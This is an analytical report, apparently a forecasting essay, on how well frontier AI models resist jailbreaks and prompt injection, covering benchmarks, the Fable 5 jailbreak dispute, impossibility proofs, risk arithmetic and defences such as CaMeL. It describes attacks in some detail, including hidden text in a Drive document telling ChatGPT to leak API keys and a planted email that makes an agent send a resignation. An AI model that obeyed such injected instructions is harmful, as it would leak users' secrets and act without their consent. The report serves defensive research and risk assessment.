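OpenAI has built similar layers. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra have classifiers that read the model's activations as it writes, and a separate monitor checks every conversation for dangerous material on hacking or biology. OpenAI says it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks before the release. That figure isn't comparable to the Institute's hours, because it measures how much computing time OpenAI spent searching, not how long it took to find a jailbreak.

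Anthropic estimates that its two-stage classifier design adds about 1% to the computing expense of running the model, so expense is unlikely to stop companies from using such classifiers on later models or extending them to more subjects. A bigger drawback is that they block some harmless requests.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Within days of Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that he had jailbroken it. He posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also said that coaxing a model past its conversational refusals is a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, and that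 doing so leaves the separate classifiers in place.

Both sides could be right, because they defined a jailbreak differently. Under the usual definition, an attack only has to get a model past its refusals. Anthropic's spokesperson counted only attacks that bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. A forecast that someone would jailbreak Fable 5 within a week would have been right under the first definition and, on Anthropic's account, wrong under the second. 0DIN, a bug-bounty company with a commercial interest in such findings, says that eleven techniques already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. This count is ambiguous too, because a technique can get past a refusal without producing anything dangerous.

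In a second case, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the finding a narrow jailbreak and argues that recalling models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry.

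Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. So although the technique got past a safeguard, it gave attackers little that was new. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

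Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Part of the model's resistance therefore depends on a setting that Anthropic can change, and the company has said it wants to reduce false alarms. If it narrows the margin too far, the next release could be easier to jailbreak even if the underlying technology has improved.

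### Protection by subject

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests covering much more than hacking and biology. An uncensored open model rewrote each request in response to the target's answers. An attack counted as successful only if at least two of three judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The table gives success rates for the strongest method.

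| Subject | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Crime and fraud | 14.7% | 3.2% |
| Privacy | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Physical safety | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| Child safety | 27.6% | 13.7% |
| Sexual, violent or culturally offensive content | 13.2% | 6.9% |
| Misinformation and politics | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Discrimination and harassment | 11.7% | 10.2% |
| Intellectual property | 3.0% | 2.6% |
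| Medical, legal and financial advice | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| All requests | 11.5% | 6.1% |

Successful attacks on cybersecurity topics fell by 96%, from 83 to 3, while those on all other subjects combined fell by 42%. This is consistent with Anthropic's hacking classifiers stopping most of the cybersecurity attacks, though Franco didn't record whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the attack.

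Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers can't explain all of the improvement. Anthropic lists fraud and scams as outside their scope, yet successful attacks involving crime and fraud also fell by more than three quarters. Better model training and some other safeguard are both plausible explanations. On harassment, misinformation and professional advice, a user would notice little difference between the two models.

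The child-safety results also show that a perfect score on plainly worded requests doesn't predict how well a model resists an attacker who can rephrase them. Both models responded safely 100% of the time on Anthropic's own test of plainly worded harmful requests about child safety. An automated attacker that could rephrase its requests succeeded on more than a quarter of Franco's requests against Opus 4.8 and about a seventh against Fable 5. The two tests don't cover identical categories, and Franco's includes lesser offences such as getting round age checks.

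Attacks that disguised a request using a fixed method, without adapting to the model's answers, succeeded 0.18% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. As with prompt injection, the remaining risk comes mainly from attackers who adapt.

Companies concentrate their protection on a few subjects, partly because a biological weapon would do so much harm and partly because some subjects are easier to block. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a category with few legitimate uses can be blocked with less disruption to ordinary customers. Hacking is harder to block than biology because network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore give vetted users fuller access.

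### Models that anyone can download

A company can't enforce any of these outside layers once it publishes a model's parameters. Whoever runs the model can switch off any classifier supplied with it and train away its refusals, as Panfilov and colleagues did. The developer also can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. The 20 minutes in the Institute's table may therefore overstate the protection, because an attacker with the parameters doesn't need to find a jailbreak.

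One defence that might still work is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The Institute describes early evidence that this can work without harming useful abilities, but says it is unclear how precise or effective the method would be in practice.

Open models also limit the benefit of protecting closed ones. In late 2025, the Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, a closed model that nobody can jailbreak keeps a dangerous ability out of general reach for less than a year, until an open model has it too. The delay still gives governments and network defenders time to prepare, but dangerous help may not be harder to get in 2027 even if the best closed models are harder to jailbreak.

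### How far hours can support a forecast

If the fortyfold increase had continued at the same rate, finding a universal jailbreak would have taken about 280 hours six months after the second model and more than 11,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work, after a year. Jailbreaking GPT-5.5 took six hours. The first two results were therefore a poor basis for predicting the next model's. This doesn't show that protection got worse, because GPT-5.5 was tested on questions about hacking instead of biology and may have come from a different company.

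The hours also depend on what the testers are given. When the Institute tested OpenAI's defences against biological misuse, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off selected protections so that the testers could study each part. A criminal would have none of this and would probably need much longer. But once somebody publishes a technique, others can use it in minutes until the developer blocks it, as happened with the first model in the Institute's table. For a closed model, how quickly the developer fixes a jailbreak therefore matters about as much as how long it takes to find.

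The number of jailbreaks rated severe could fall simply because freely available tools improve, even if models remain exactly as easy to break. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for hacking jailbreaks that depends partly on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. In its example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone had published the flaw, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

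The evidence supports a fairly confident forecast that experts will keep finding universal jailbreaks, since the Institute had found one in every system it tested up to late 2025 and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one for its models. It is less certain that experts will need days or weeks to jailbreak the best-protected closed models on biology and hacking, while most other subjects remain much easier. A precise forecasting question would be whether a given team with specified access will find a universal jailbreak on a particular subject in a particular company's model within, say, 100 hours.

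## What experts predict and how earlier predictions fared

In December 2025, two organisations with different interests predicted that prompt injection will probably never be eliminated. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that there is a "good chance" nobody will ever fix it as thoroughly as programmers can fix SQL injection. Two weeks later OpenAI, which sells agents, called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people.

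Neither organisation gave a number, and their prediction that nobody will fully solve prompt injection is compatible with almost any attack success rate. It would hold whether an assistant forwarded private mail in response to one hostile email in five or one in a million. A useful forecast has to separate this prediction from the claims that developers will steadily reduce prompt injection or have already solved it for practical purposes.

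### Never fully solved

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them for the outsider's benefit. David C argues that programmers can't fix this flaw in a language model, as they usually can in other programs, because the model has no boundary between instructions and data. He concludes that developers should limit the damage an attack can do, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

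David C also expects a wave of breaches like those caused by SQL injection if developers now build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. A similar wave could come even if each new model resists attacks better than the last, because there would be many more agents to attack.

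In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) concluded more bluntly that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against" prompt injection. He was discussing an attack on ChatGPT that began with a document shared to the victim's Google Drive. The document contained a 300-word command in white, size-one text. The command was for ChatGPT to search the drive for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, when the user asked for a summary of a meeting, and to add the keys to a web address that would send them to the attacker.

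### Steadily reduced

In the same December post, OpenAI also predicted that finding attacks automatically and training against them will "materially reduce real-world risk over time". Its long-term goal is an agent that people can trust as they would a competent colleague who knows about security, which is a lower standard than immunity because such colleagues can still be fooled.

In one example from the post, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

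The record since then is mixed, but Anthropic's gains on Gray Swan's IPI benchmark prompted a more hopeful comment from Schneier. He wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that prevention is "impossible in the general case" but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

This doesn't contradict the 2025 post. Some attacks still succeed against Opus 5, so it isn't secure in the sense Schneier meant then. In 2026 Schneier added a judgement about the trend. In an essay that July, Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued that because AI systems have become much better at resisting injection, they will also get better at not carrying out requests in a literal way that the user never wanted.

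Willison's view has moved in the same direction. In 2022, he wrote, "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, was surprised that 6,000 emails had failed to extract a secret from an assistant built on Opus 4.6, and thought the labs' training did seem to make attacks much harder. But the assistant's instructions forbade it to reveal credentials, run code or send data in response to an email. Qin and colleagues found that careful instructions like these help large models a great deal, so an assistant without them may be less robust.

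Willison's advice to avoid agents where an attack could do irreversible damage has changed much less than his view of the models, because the advice depends on the worst an attacker could do. In August 2026, he agreed that an agent at risk of attack is safe only in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no valuable passwords.

### Solved for practical purposes

The most optimistic statements are about Anthropic's products. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder went further, writing in a headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" injection in browsers.

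The headline relies on Auto Mode, which scans incoming content for hidden instructions before the model reads it and blocks dangerous actions before they run. With both safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browsing scenarios, compared with 3.7% of attempts against the model alone. If the attempts were independent, zero successes at ten attempts per scenario would put the true success rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. But nobody wrote these attacks for Opus 5, so the bound doesn't cover attackers who study that model and its safeguards.

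A second safeguard helps less if it misses the same attacks as the first. Suppose each misses a tenth of the attacks that would fool the model. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss one in a hundred of those attacks, and the attack success rate falls from 3.7% to 0.037%. If they miss the same attacks, it falls only to 0.37%. Some overlap seems likely, because an email that looks like ordinary office business gives neither safeguard much to detect.

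Safeguards can matter more than a new model. In the browsing test that Anthropic published in 2025, Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, each had an attack success rate of 13.8% on their own. Improved safeguards cut those rates to 2.0% and 1.9%. Anyone forecasting how often attacks will succeed in real use therefore has to predict the safeguards as well as the model.

Safeguards also leave some attacks possible. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, a blog post about Cherny's remarks, points out that a model which resists hijacking will still follow a malicious instruction in its own persona file, which tells an agent how to behave. An owner who downloads such a file from a stranger lets that stranger instruct the agent with the owner's authority, without needing an injection.

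### A theorem about guardrails

Schneier's remark that "we know" prevention is impossible is stronger than what he wrote six months earlier. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published in January 2026, he and Raghavan wrote that general safeguards are impossible with today's language models, but that nobody knows whether a model could be immune while taking trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel.

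The most likely basis for the stronger claim is a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unprovable. The magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the work in May 2026. According to NIST, one implication is that there will always be some way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules.

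Vassilev starts with a policy and the set Γ of all prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks. Γ is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by putting harmless text in front of it. A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if p proves T. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T, concerning some prompt in Γ, such that

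C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

The proof takes five steps:

1. Pick a number n, and let T be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T must be true for infinitely many prompts in it.
3. Write a program that searches through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs until it finds a prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of T, then outputs that prompt.
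4. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For a large enough n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would output x, and T would be false. So the search never succeeds, and the checker can't prove T even where it is true.

The argument goes wrong when it applies this result to attacks. The statement the checker can't prove is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, but a guardrail only has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden, which doesn't require that length. The proof assumes that a program can already make this decision, because the search in step 3 goes through the forbidden prompts one by one.

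The theorem applies to a chatbot that refuses every prompt, because its Γ contains every possible string, yet no attack on that chatbot can succeed. The theorem therefore can't show that attackers will always succeed. Such a chatbot is useless, so a sound impossibility argument would have to take into account what the system is supposed to do for its users.

Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. In one case of that proof, short programs can output every forbidden prompt, which makes T false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker can't prove T, but failing to prove a false statement is not a weakness in a checker.

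A commenter on Schneier's post raised a different objection, that the paper behind the claim is about jailbreaks and that other architectures might avoid the problem. If the paper is Vassilev's, the first point is largely right. Vassilev names jailbreaking as the subject and considers attacks through the main prompt interface, although one listed technique involves confusing text in retrieved documents. Vassilev anticipates the second point, saying that the theorem covers every architecture because all of them compute. That would matter for a defence that has to judge whether an email is hostile, but not for a design in which an email's text can never trigger a data transfer, since such a design doesn't need to judge the email.

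Two papers reach similar conclusions about jailbreaks through different arguments. *Mission Impossible* (2024) proves that an attacker with a limited ability to shift a model's output can probably find a jailbreak, unless the model's likely answers are concentrated in an extremely safe region. *Jailbreak Paradox* (2024) argues that nobody can build a perfect jailbreak classifier without a fixed, deterministic definition of alignment. That exception matters for prompt injection because some of its harms have fixed definitions. For instance, a program can check whether an assistant is about to send mail to an address outside the owner's contacts.

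Even if Vassilev's conclusion were right, it would mean only that some successful attack exists. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find one, and that adding rules against newly discovered attacks makes the attackers' task harder. A forecaster could therefore accept the conclusion and still expect attack success rates to fall every year.

### The email that might be true

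*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes a more convincing argument because it concerns injection itself and accounts for the need to keep assistants useful. Suppose an assistant receives an email asking it to arrange a travel refund and claiming that the head of the department has approved it. The assistant should arrange the refund only if the approval is real. An assistant that believes every such claim will pay fraudulent refunds, but ignoring them all would mean rejecting genuine requests.

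They build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions that permit it. An attacker can lie about any of these. For example, a forged quotation from the user misrepresents the sender, and an invented company policy misrepresents the conditions. The attacker can also appeal to the user's interests, perhaps by writing that an important client has been waiting and may leave.

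Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian present the argument informally, but its core fits in one line. If a true request and a false one look identical to the assistant, and it has no other information, it must treat them alike:

chance of acting on the false request = chance of acting on the true request

An assistant that acts on only 1% of these frauds will therefore act on only 1% of the matching honest requests, no matter how intelligent it is or how much training it gets.

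The argument is weaker when the assistant can get more information. It could look up the approval in the department's records or ask its owner, though this would cause some delay and interruption. The argument also doesn't apply to requests that are almost never honest. A stranger has no good reason to ask for three of the owner's private emails, so an assistant loses almost nothing by always refusing. The argument therefore implies a minimum attack success rate only for plausible requests that the assistant has no way to check.

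The paper's experiments show that current defences have failure rates well above any such floor. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. One version claims that company rules already authorise the assistant to send an acknowledgement, while the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing, but Llama-3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%.

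These failures aren't examples of the impossibility, because the user had asked only for a summary, which gave the assistant enough information to hold back. A better model could pass this test without knowing whether any of the claims were true. The result does show that training against one style of injection can leave a model no better, or even worse, at handling another. An automated attacker that manipulated the context this way succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

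If Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are right, attackers will turn to plausible lies as models learn to ignore crude commands. Attack success rates on existing benchmarks could then keep falling while the success rate of attackers who lie skillfully levels off.

### Forecasters and an earlier robustness test

None of the experts quoted above gave a probability or a date for their predictions. The prediction-market question about open-weight models calls for probabilities, but it is too vague to help. An older case in which forecasters gave numbers is a better guide to how far to trust forecasts of robustness.

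In August 2021, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group launched a contest to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters competed on the Hypermind platform, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Three of the benchmarks measured capability. The fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, measured how often a classifier still labels small images correctly after an attacker has subtly altered them.

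| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images under attack) | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

Progress was faster than forecast on all three capability benchmarks and slower only on robustness. The mathematics forecast was far too low. Forecasters had expected scores to pass 50% in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast. A separate team of forecasters, whom he paid for a prediction, gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% by 2026. The robustness forecast was off by much less, and forecasters had considered a result like the actual one reasonably possible.

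Forecasters also underestimated AI capabilities in later contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined predictions about four AI milestones that models had reached by mid-2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other subjects, had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists in the field 24.6%. For a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The same forecasters were too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they weren't cautious about all technology.

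The one robustness benchmark in Steinhardt's contest is a reason not to raise every forecast of injection resistance on the assumption that AI always moves faster than people expect. But it is only one result, and altered images contain no commands, so it is weak evidence about whether a model can learn whose instructions to follow. Willison's surprise at the 6,000 failed emails is a small piece of evidence for raising the forecasts.

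### Setting a probability

This worked example uses the question proposed earlier: will the middle model of the three leading companies score below 5% on the first version of the IPI benchmark by June 30, 2027? All the probabilities below are illustrative, and a forecaster who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

The starting point is the record of robustness forecasts. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from very few observations, is

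(successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

Robustness did not beat the forecast in its only trial, so Laplace's rule of succession gives it a 33% chance of beating the next one. Capability beat the forecast in all three of its trials, so the same rule gives it 80%. The starting estimate for a robustness target that seems to have even odds is therefore about one in three.

The halving times calculated earlier differ too much to be useful, so it is better to consider each company separately. The median score is below 5% if at least two of the three models score below 5%.

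Anthropic's Opus 5 was already at 2.0% in July 2026, so Anthropic's chance of success is perhaps 95%. GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0% and needs a fourfold reduction. The two measured steps between GPT models were reductions of 52% and 4%, so a 30% chance seems generous enough for OpenAI. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 9.2% on the updated version of the benchmark, but the question covers Google's most expensive model, which may do better or worse. If Google's chance is 45% and the three outcomes are independent, the chance that at least two companies succeed is 59%. It would be lower if OpenAI and Google tend to succeed or fail together.

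The 33% comes from a single result on image classifiers, so it deserves much less weight than the trend. With a quarter of the weight on the record and the rest on the trend, the estimate is

0.25 × 33% + 0.75 × 59% ≈ 53%

This assumes that the question doesn't end up void because everyone has moved to the updated benchmark.

The question uses a fixed attack set, so the 53% needs no discount for adaptive attackers. A forecast about a determined attacker does. One way to set the discount is to compare how much two models differ on a standard test with how much they differ when the attacker adapts:

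carry-over = ln(improvement against the adaptive attacker) ÷ ln(improvement on the standard test)

A carry-over of 1 means the whole improvement survives, and 0 means none of it does. Results from earlier sections cover nearly the full range. SecAlign's training cut the success of a fixed template sevenfold but that of an adaptive search only 1.04-fold, a carry-over of 0.02. In coding, Sonnet 5 did 41 times better than Sonnet 4.6 against the automated attacker Shade and 33 times better against human experts, a carry-over of 0.94. Comparing Sonnet 5 with Opus 4.8 gives 0.45.

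With a carry-over of 0.5, a fourfold improvement against fixed attacks means only a twofold improvement against an adaptive attacker. A model would have to improve 16-fold on the fixed set to become four times as resistant to the adaptive attacker. None of the eight comparisons between older and newer models showed an improvement close to that, although two good releases in a row could achieve it. A forecaster might therefore give about a 15% chance that the middle model's resistance to adaptive attackers will improve fourfold by the same date.

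The forecaster should name in advance a result that would change the estimate. For the benchmark question, a good choice is the score of Google's next flagship model. If it scores below 5%, Google and Anthropic will probably settle the question between them, and the estimate should rise from 53% to about 90%. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their chances. If the forecaster gives a score below 5% a 35% chance, a worse score should therefore lower the estimate to about 33%, since 0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 33% ≈ 53%. A forecaster who would hardly lower the estimate after a worse score should start above 53%.

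The most useful evidence on adaptive attackers would come from a live contest in which experts directly attack a company's old and new flagship models. If the new model's advantage is as large there as on the fixed benchmark, the carry-over is close to 1, and the 15% estimate should rise much of the way to the estimate for fixed attacks.

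## What the trend means for when autonomous agents can be deployed

A company deciding whether to let agents run its mailboxes needs to know the attack success rate, but it also has to estimate how many hostile messages the agents will read and how much damage a successful attack could do.

### From attack success to compromised mailboxes

The basic calculation is

expected compromises per day = items read per day × share that are hostile × attack success rate

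Suppose a company's agents read one million emails a day, and one email in 10,000 contains an injection. The agents would then read 100 injections a day. On the first version of the IPI benchmark, single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, the company would average one compromise every five days with Opus 5 and 3.1 a day with Sol.

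With Opus 5, the company has 73 compromises a year, but the owner of a single mailbox can expect one about every 137 years. With Sol, the owner can expect one about every nine years.

Suppose the company can accept one compromise a year. Opus 5's attack success rate would have to fall 73-fold, which takes about six halvings. If the rate halves every 39 days, as it did between the last two Opus models on this benchmark, the company would wait about eight months. If it halves every 1,130 days, the pace between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the company would wait 19 years. Each halving time comes from only two models, so these figures are not predictions, but they show how much the date depends on the assumed pace.

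The share of hostile emails is even less certain, and it could rise. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at agents. A tenfold rise would cancel a little over three halvings, or about four months of progress at the fast pace and ten years at the slow one. If the share doubled every year, the company would have more compromises each year at the slow pace even though the models kept improving.

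The benchmark rates probably overstate the danger from an ordinary injection, since Gray Swan kept attacks that had worked on several models. But an average doesn't show how compromises cluster. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. An average of 73 compromises a year could mean several quiet years and then hundreds of compromises in one morning. A security team that can handle one case every five days might not cope with hundreds at once.

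### Actions that someone can undo

The company can work backwards from the loss it is willing to accept:

acceptable attack success rate = acceptable loss per day ÷ (hostile items per day × loss per compromise)

Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of $1,000 a day. If its agents can only move messages between folders, a successful injection might cost $20 to fix, and the company could accept an attack success rate of 50%. If the agents can send customer records to outsiders and each leak costs $500,000, the acceptable rate falls to 0.002%. The dollar figures are invented, but they show how a model that is safe enough for one job can have an attack success rate 100 times too high for another.

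Most of that difference comes from whether someone can undo the action. Nobody can recall customer records once a stranger has copied them, but software can allow time to undo some other actions, for instance by holding outgoing mail for an hour or keeping deleted messages for a month. These measures only work if somebody notices the problem in time, and a hijacked agent may not mention what it did.

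An agent that keeps notes between conversations may also store a planted instruction and follow it weeks later, so reversing the first harmful action doesn't end the attack. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks on agents that research teams demonstrated within ten days in July 2026, including one that involved poisoned memory.

Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is much less likely than its other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. This should reduce accidents, but it may help less against prompt injection, because the result comes from a general test of the model's behaviour, and an attacker can present a harmful action as one the user has already approved.

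### Results with safeguards on

Most users of commercial agents have some protection besides the model's own training. Anthropic's Auto Mode uses probes to scan incoming content and a classifier to block dangerous actions. Many of Anthropic's products run the probes even when the classifier is off. The table shows results from Anthropic's July 2026 report on Opus 5, with these safeguards on and thinking enabled for all models. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

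| Test and model | Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Reduction due to safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing, Opus 5 | Auto Mode | 0% | 0 of 129 | complete in this test |
| Browsing, Opus 4.8 | Auto Mode | 0.08% | 1 of 129 | about 400-fold |
| Coding, Opus 5 | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 | 3.1-fold |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | Probes | 2.09% | 15 of 40 | 3.4-fold |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | Probes | 0.41% | 11 of 40 | 1.1-fold |
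| Computer use, Opus 5 | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 2.2-fold |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | Probes | 5.11% | 8 of 14 | 1.4-fold |

In browsing, Auto Mode reduced hijacking of Opus 4.8 far more than switching to Opus 5 would have, since Opus 5 without safeguards was only about nine times harder to hijack. Auto Mode's 400-fold reduction equals between eight and nine halvings. A company that could count on that reduction in every setting would avoid waiting 11 months at the fast pace of improvement, or 27 years at the slow one.

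It probably can't count on that. Probes alone gave less than two halvings in coding and computer use. They also did little for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that attackers broke it within 200 attempts in 57.1% of computer-use scenarios with safeguards on and 78.6% without them. The classifier that checks actions may explain Auto Mode's advantage, because sending data to an unknown address can look suspicious even when the email that prompted it did not. But Anthropic hasn't published browsing results with probes alone, and an attacker who practised against Auto Mode might do much better.

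In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a stronger version of Shade succeeded in 18.21% of coding attempts against Opus 5 with probes on, and broke all 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained this version for longer and on more varied attacks. It had also practised on those same scenarios, and Anthropic considers the test a stress test that is probably harsher than real attacks. Even so, anyone who had treated July's 0.18% as the risk from a determined attacker would have underestimated it by a factor of about 100.

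The same report shows that a customer's protection can depend on a model the customer didn't choose. In the test with the stronger attacker, the hacking classifier passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have been easier to handle, because the classifier had removed the ones that looked most like hacking. An attacker might also learn to include text that triggers the switch to the weaker model.

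Anthropic also corrected its July figures for Opus 5 with thinking off, after Gray Swan found that it had left thinking on by mistake. In the July figures, thinking had seemed to make almost no difference in computer use. With the correct settings and no safeguards, injection attempts succeeded 3.57% of the time with thinking off and 0.18% with it on. A company that turns thinking off to save money would therefore make attempts about 20 times as likely to succeed in computer use, and probes would offset little of that increase, since they lowered the 3.57% rate only to 3.29%.

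### How much zero out of 129 proves

Auto Mode's perfect score in browsing is the best result any company has published for a test of this kind, but the number of scenarios limits what it can show. Suppose attackers with ten attempts would succeed in a share q of all browsing situations. If the test scenarios are independent and representative of those situations, the chance of seeing no failures in 129 of them is (1 − q)^129. Setting this equal to 5% gives

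q = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

The result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence. If 100 attackers a day each made ten attempts on a company's agents, the company could have between zero and about 840 compromises a year.

Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same bound, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 scenarios without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.001% takes about 300,000. Writing that many realistic scenarios by hand would be impractical, so testing alone is unlikely to show that an agent is safe enough for work where one mistake would be a disaster.

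In September, Anthropic reported 0 of 110 for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 with Auto Mode on. Adding these to the 129 would not justify a tighter bound, because the two sets are unlikely to be independent. The September test looks like a revision of the July one, and its attacks also came from work against Opus 4.7. The older Fable 5 failed once, in an attempt where Opus 4.8 had taken over.

The assumption that the test scenarios are representative is harder to defend than the arithmetic, because the agent always sees the attack and the attackers weren't trying to beat Auto Mode.

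### Designs that limit the damage

Some designs accept that attackers will sometimes fool the model and restrict what it can do afterwards. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes one called CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, which separates the reading of untrusted content from the control of actions. If the owner of a mailbox asks for the printing firm's latest invoice to go to the accounts team, CaMeL works as follows:

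1. A privileged model reads the owner's request but none of the emails. It writes a plan: find the firm's latest email, extract the invoice, and send it to accounts.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the invoice.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

A request in the email for private messages may completely fool the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything, and the plan has no step that sends private messages. If the email gives a false address for the accounts team, the policy can block the outgoing message because the address came from an untrusted source.

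CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo. Its developers report that it completed 77% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Someone also has to write and update the security policies. The design works poorly for some requests. If the owner says "do whatever this email asks", the privileged model can't write a plan, because the plan depends on text it isn't allowed to read.

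CaMeL also can't detect a lie that fits the plan. If a fraudster sends a convincing invoice with the wrong bank details, the program will deliver it to the accounts team as the owner asked. A hostile email can make the quarantined model leave a deadline out of a summary.

For a forecaster, the main advantage of such a design is that its protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection. A program that blocks mail to any address from an untrusted source will do so however persuasive the injected text is. Better attackers can still look for mistakes in the program or its policies, but developers can find and fix those as they would other software bugs.

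*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several simpler designs. In the most restrictive one, the model only picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result, so no email can influence it. It can open the right settings page but can't answer a question about a message. Another design gives each document to a separate model that may return only a limited answer, such as yes or no. This works for sorting job applications by whether the applicant has a licence, and a hostile application can corrupt only its own answer. The design works badly when the useful information doesn't fit the allowed answers.

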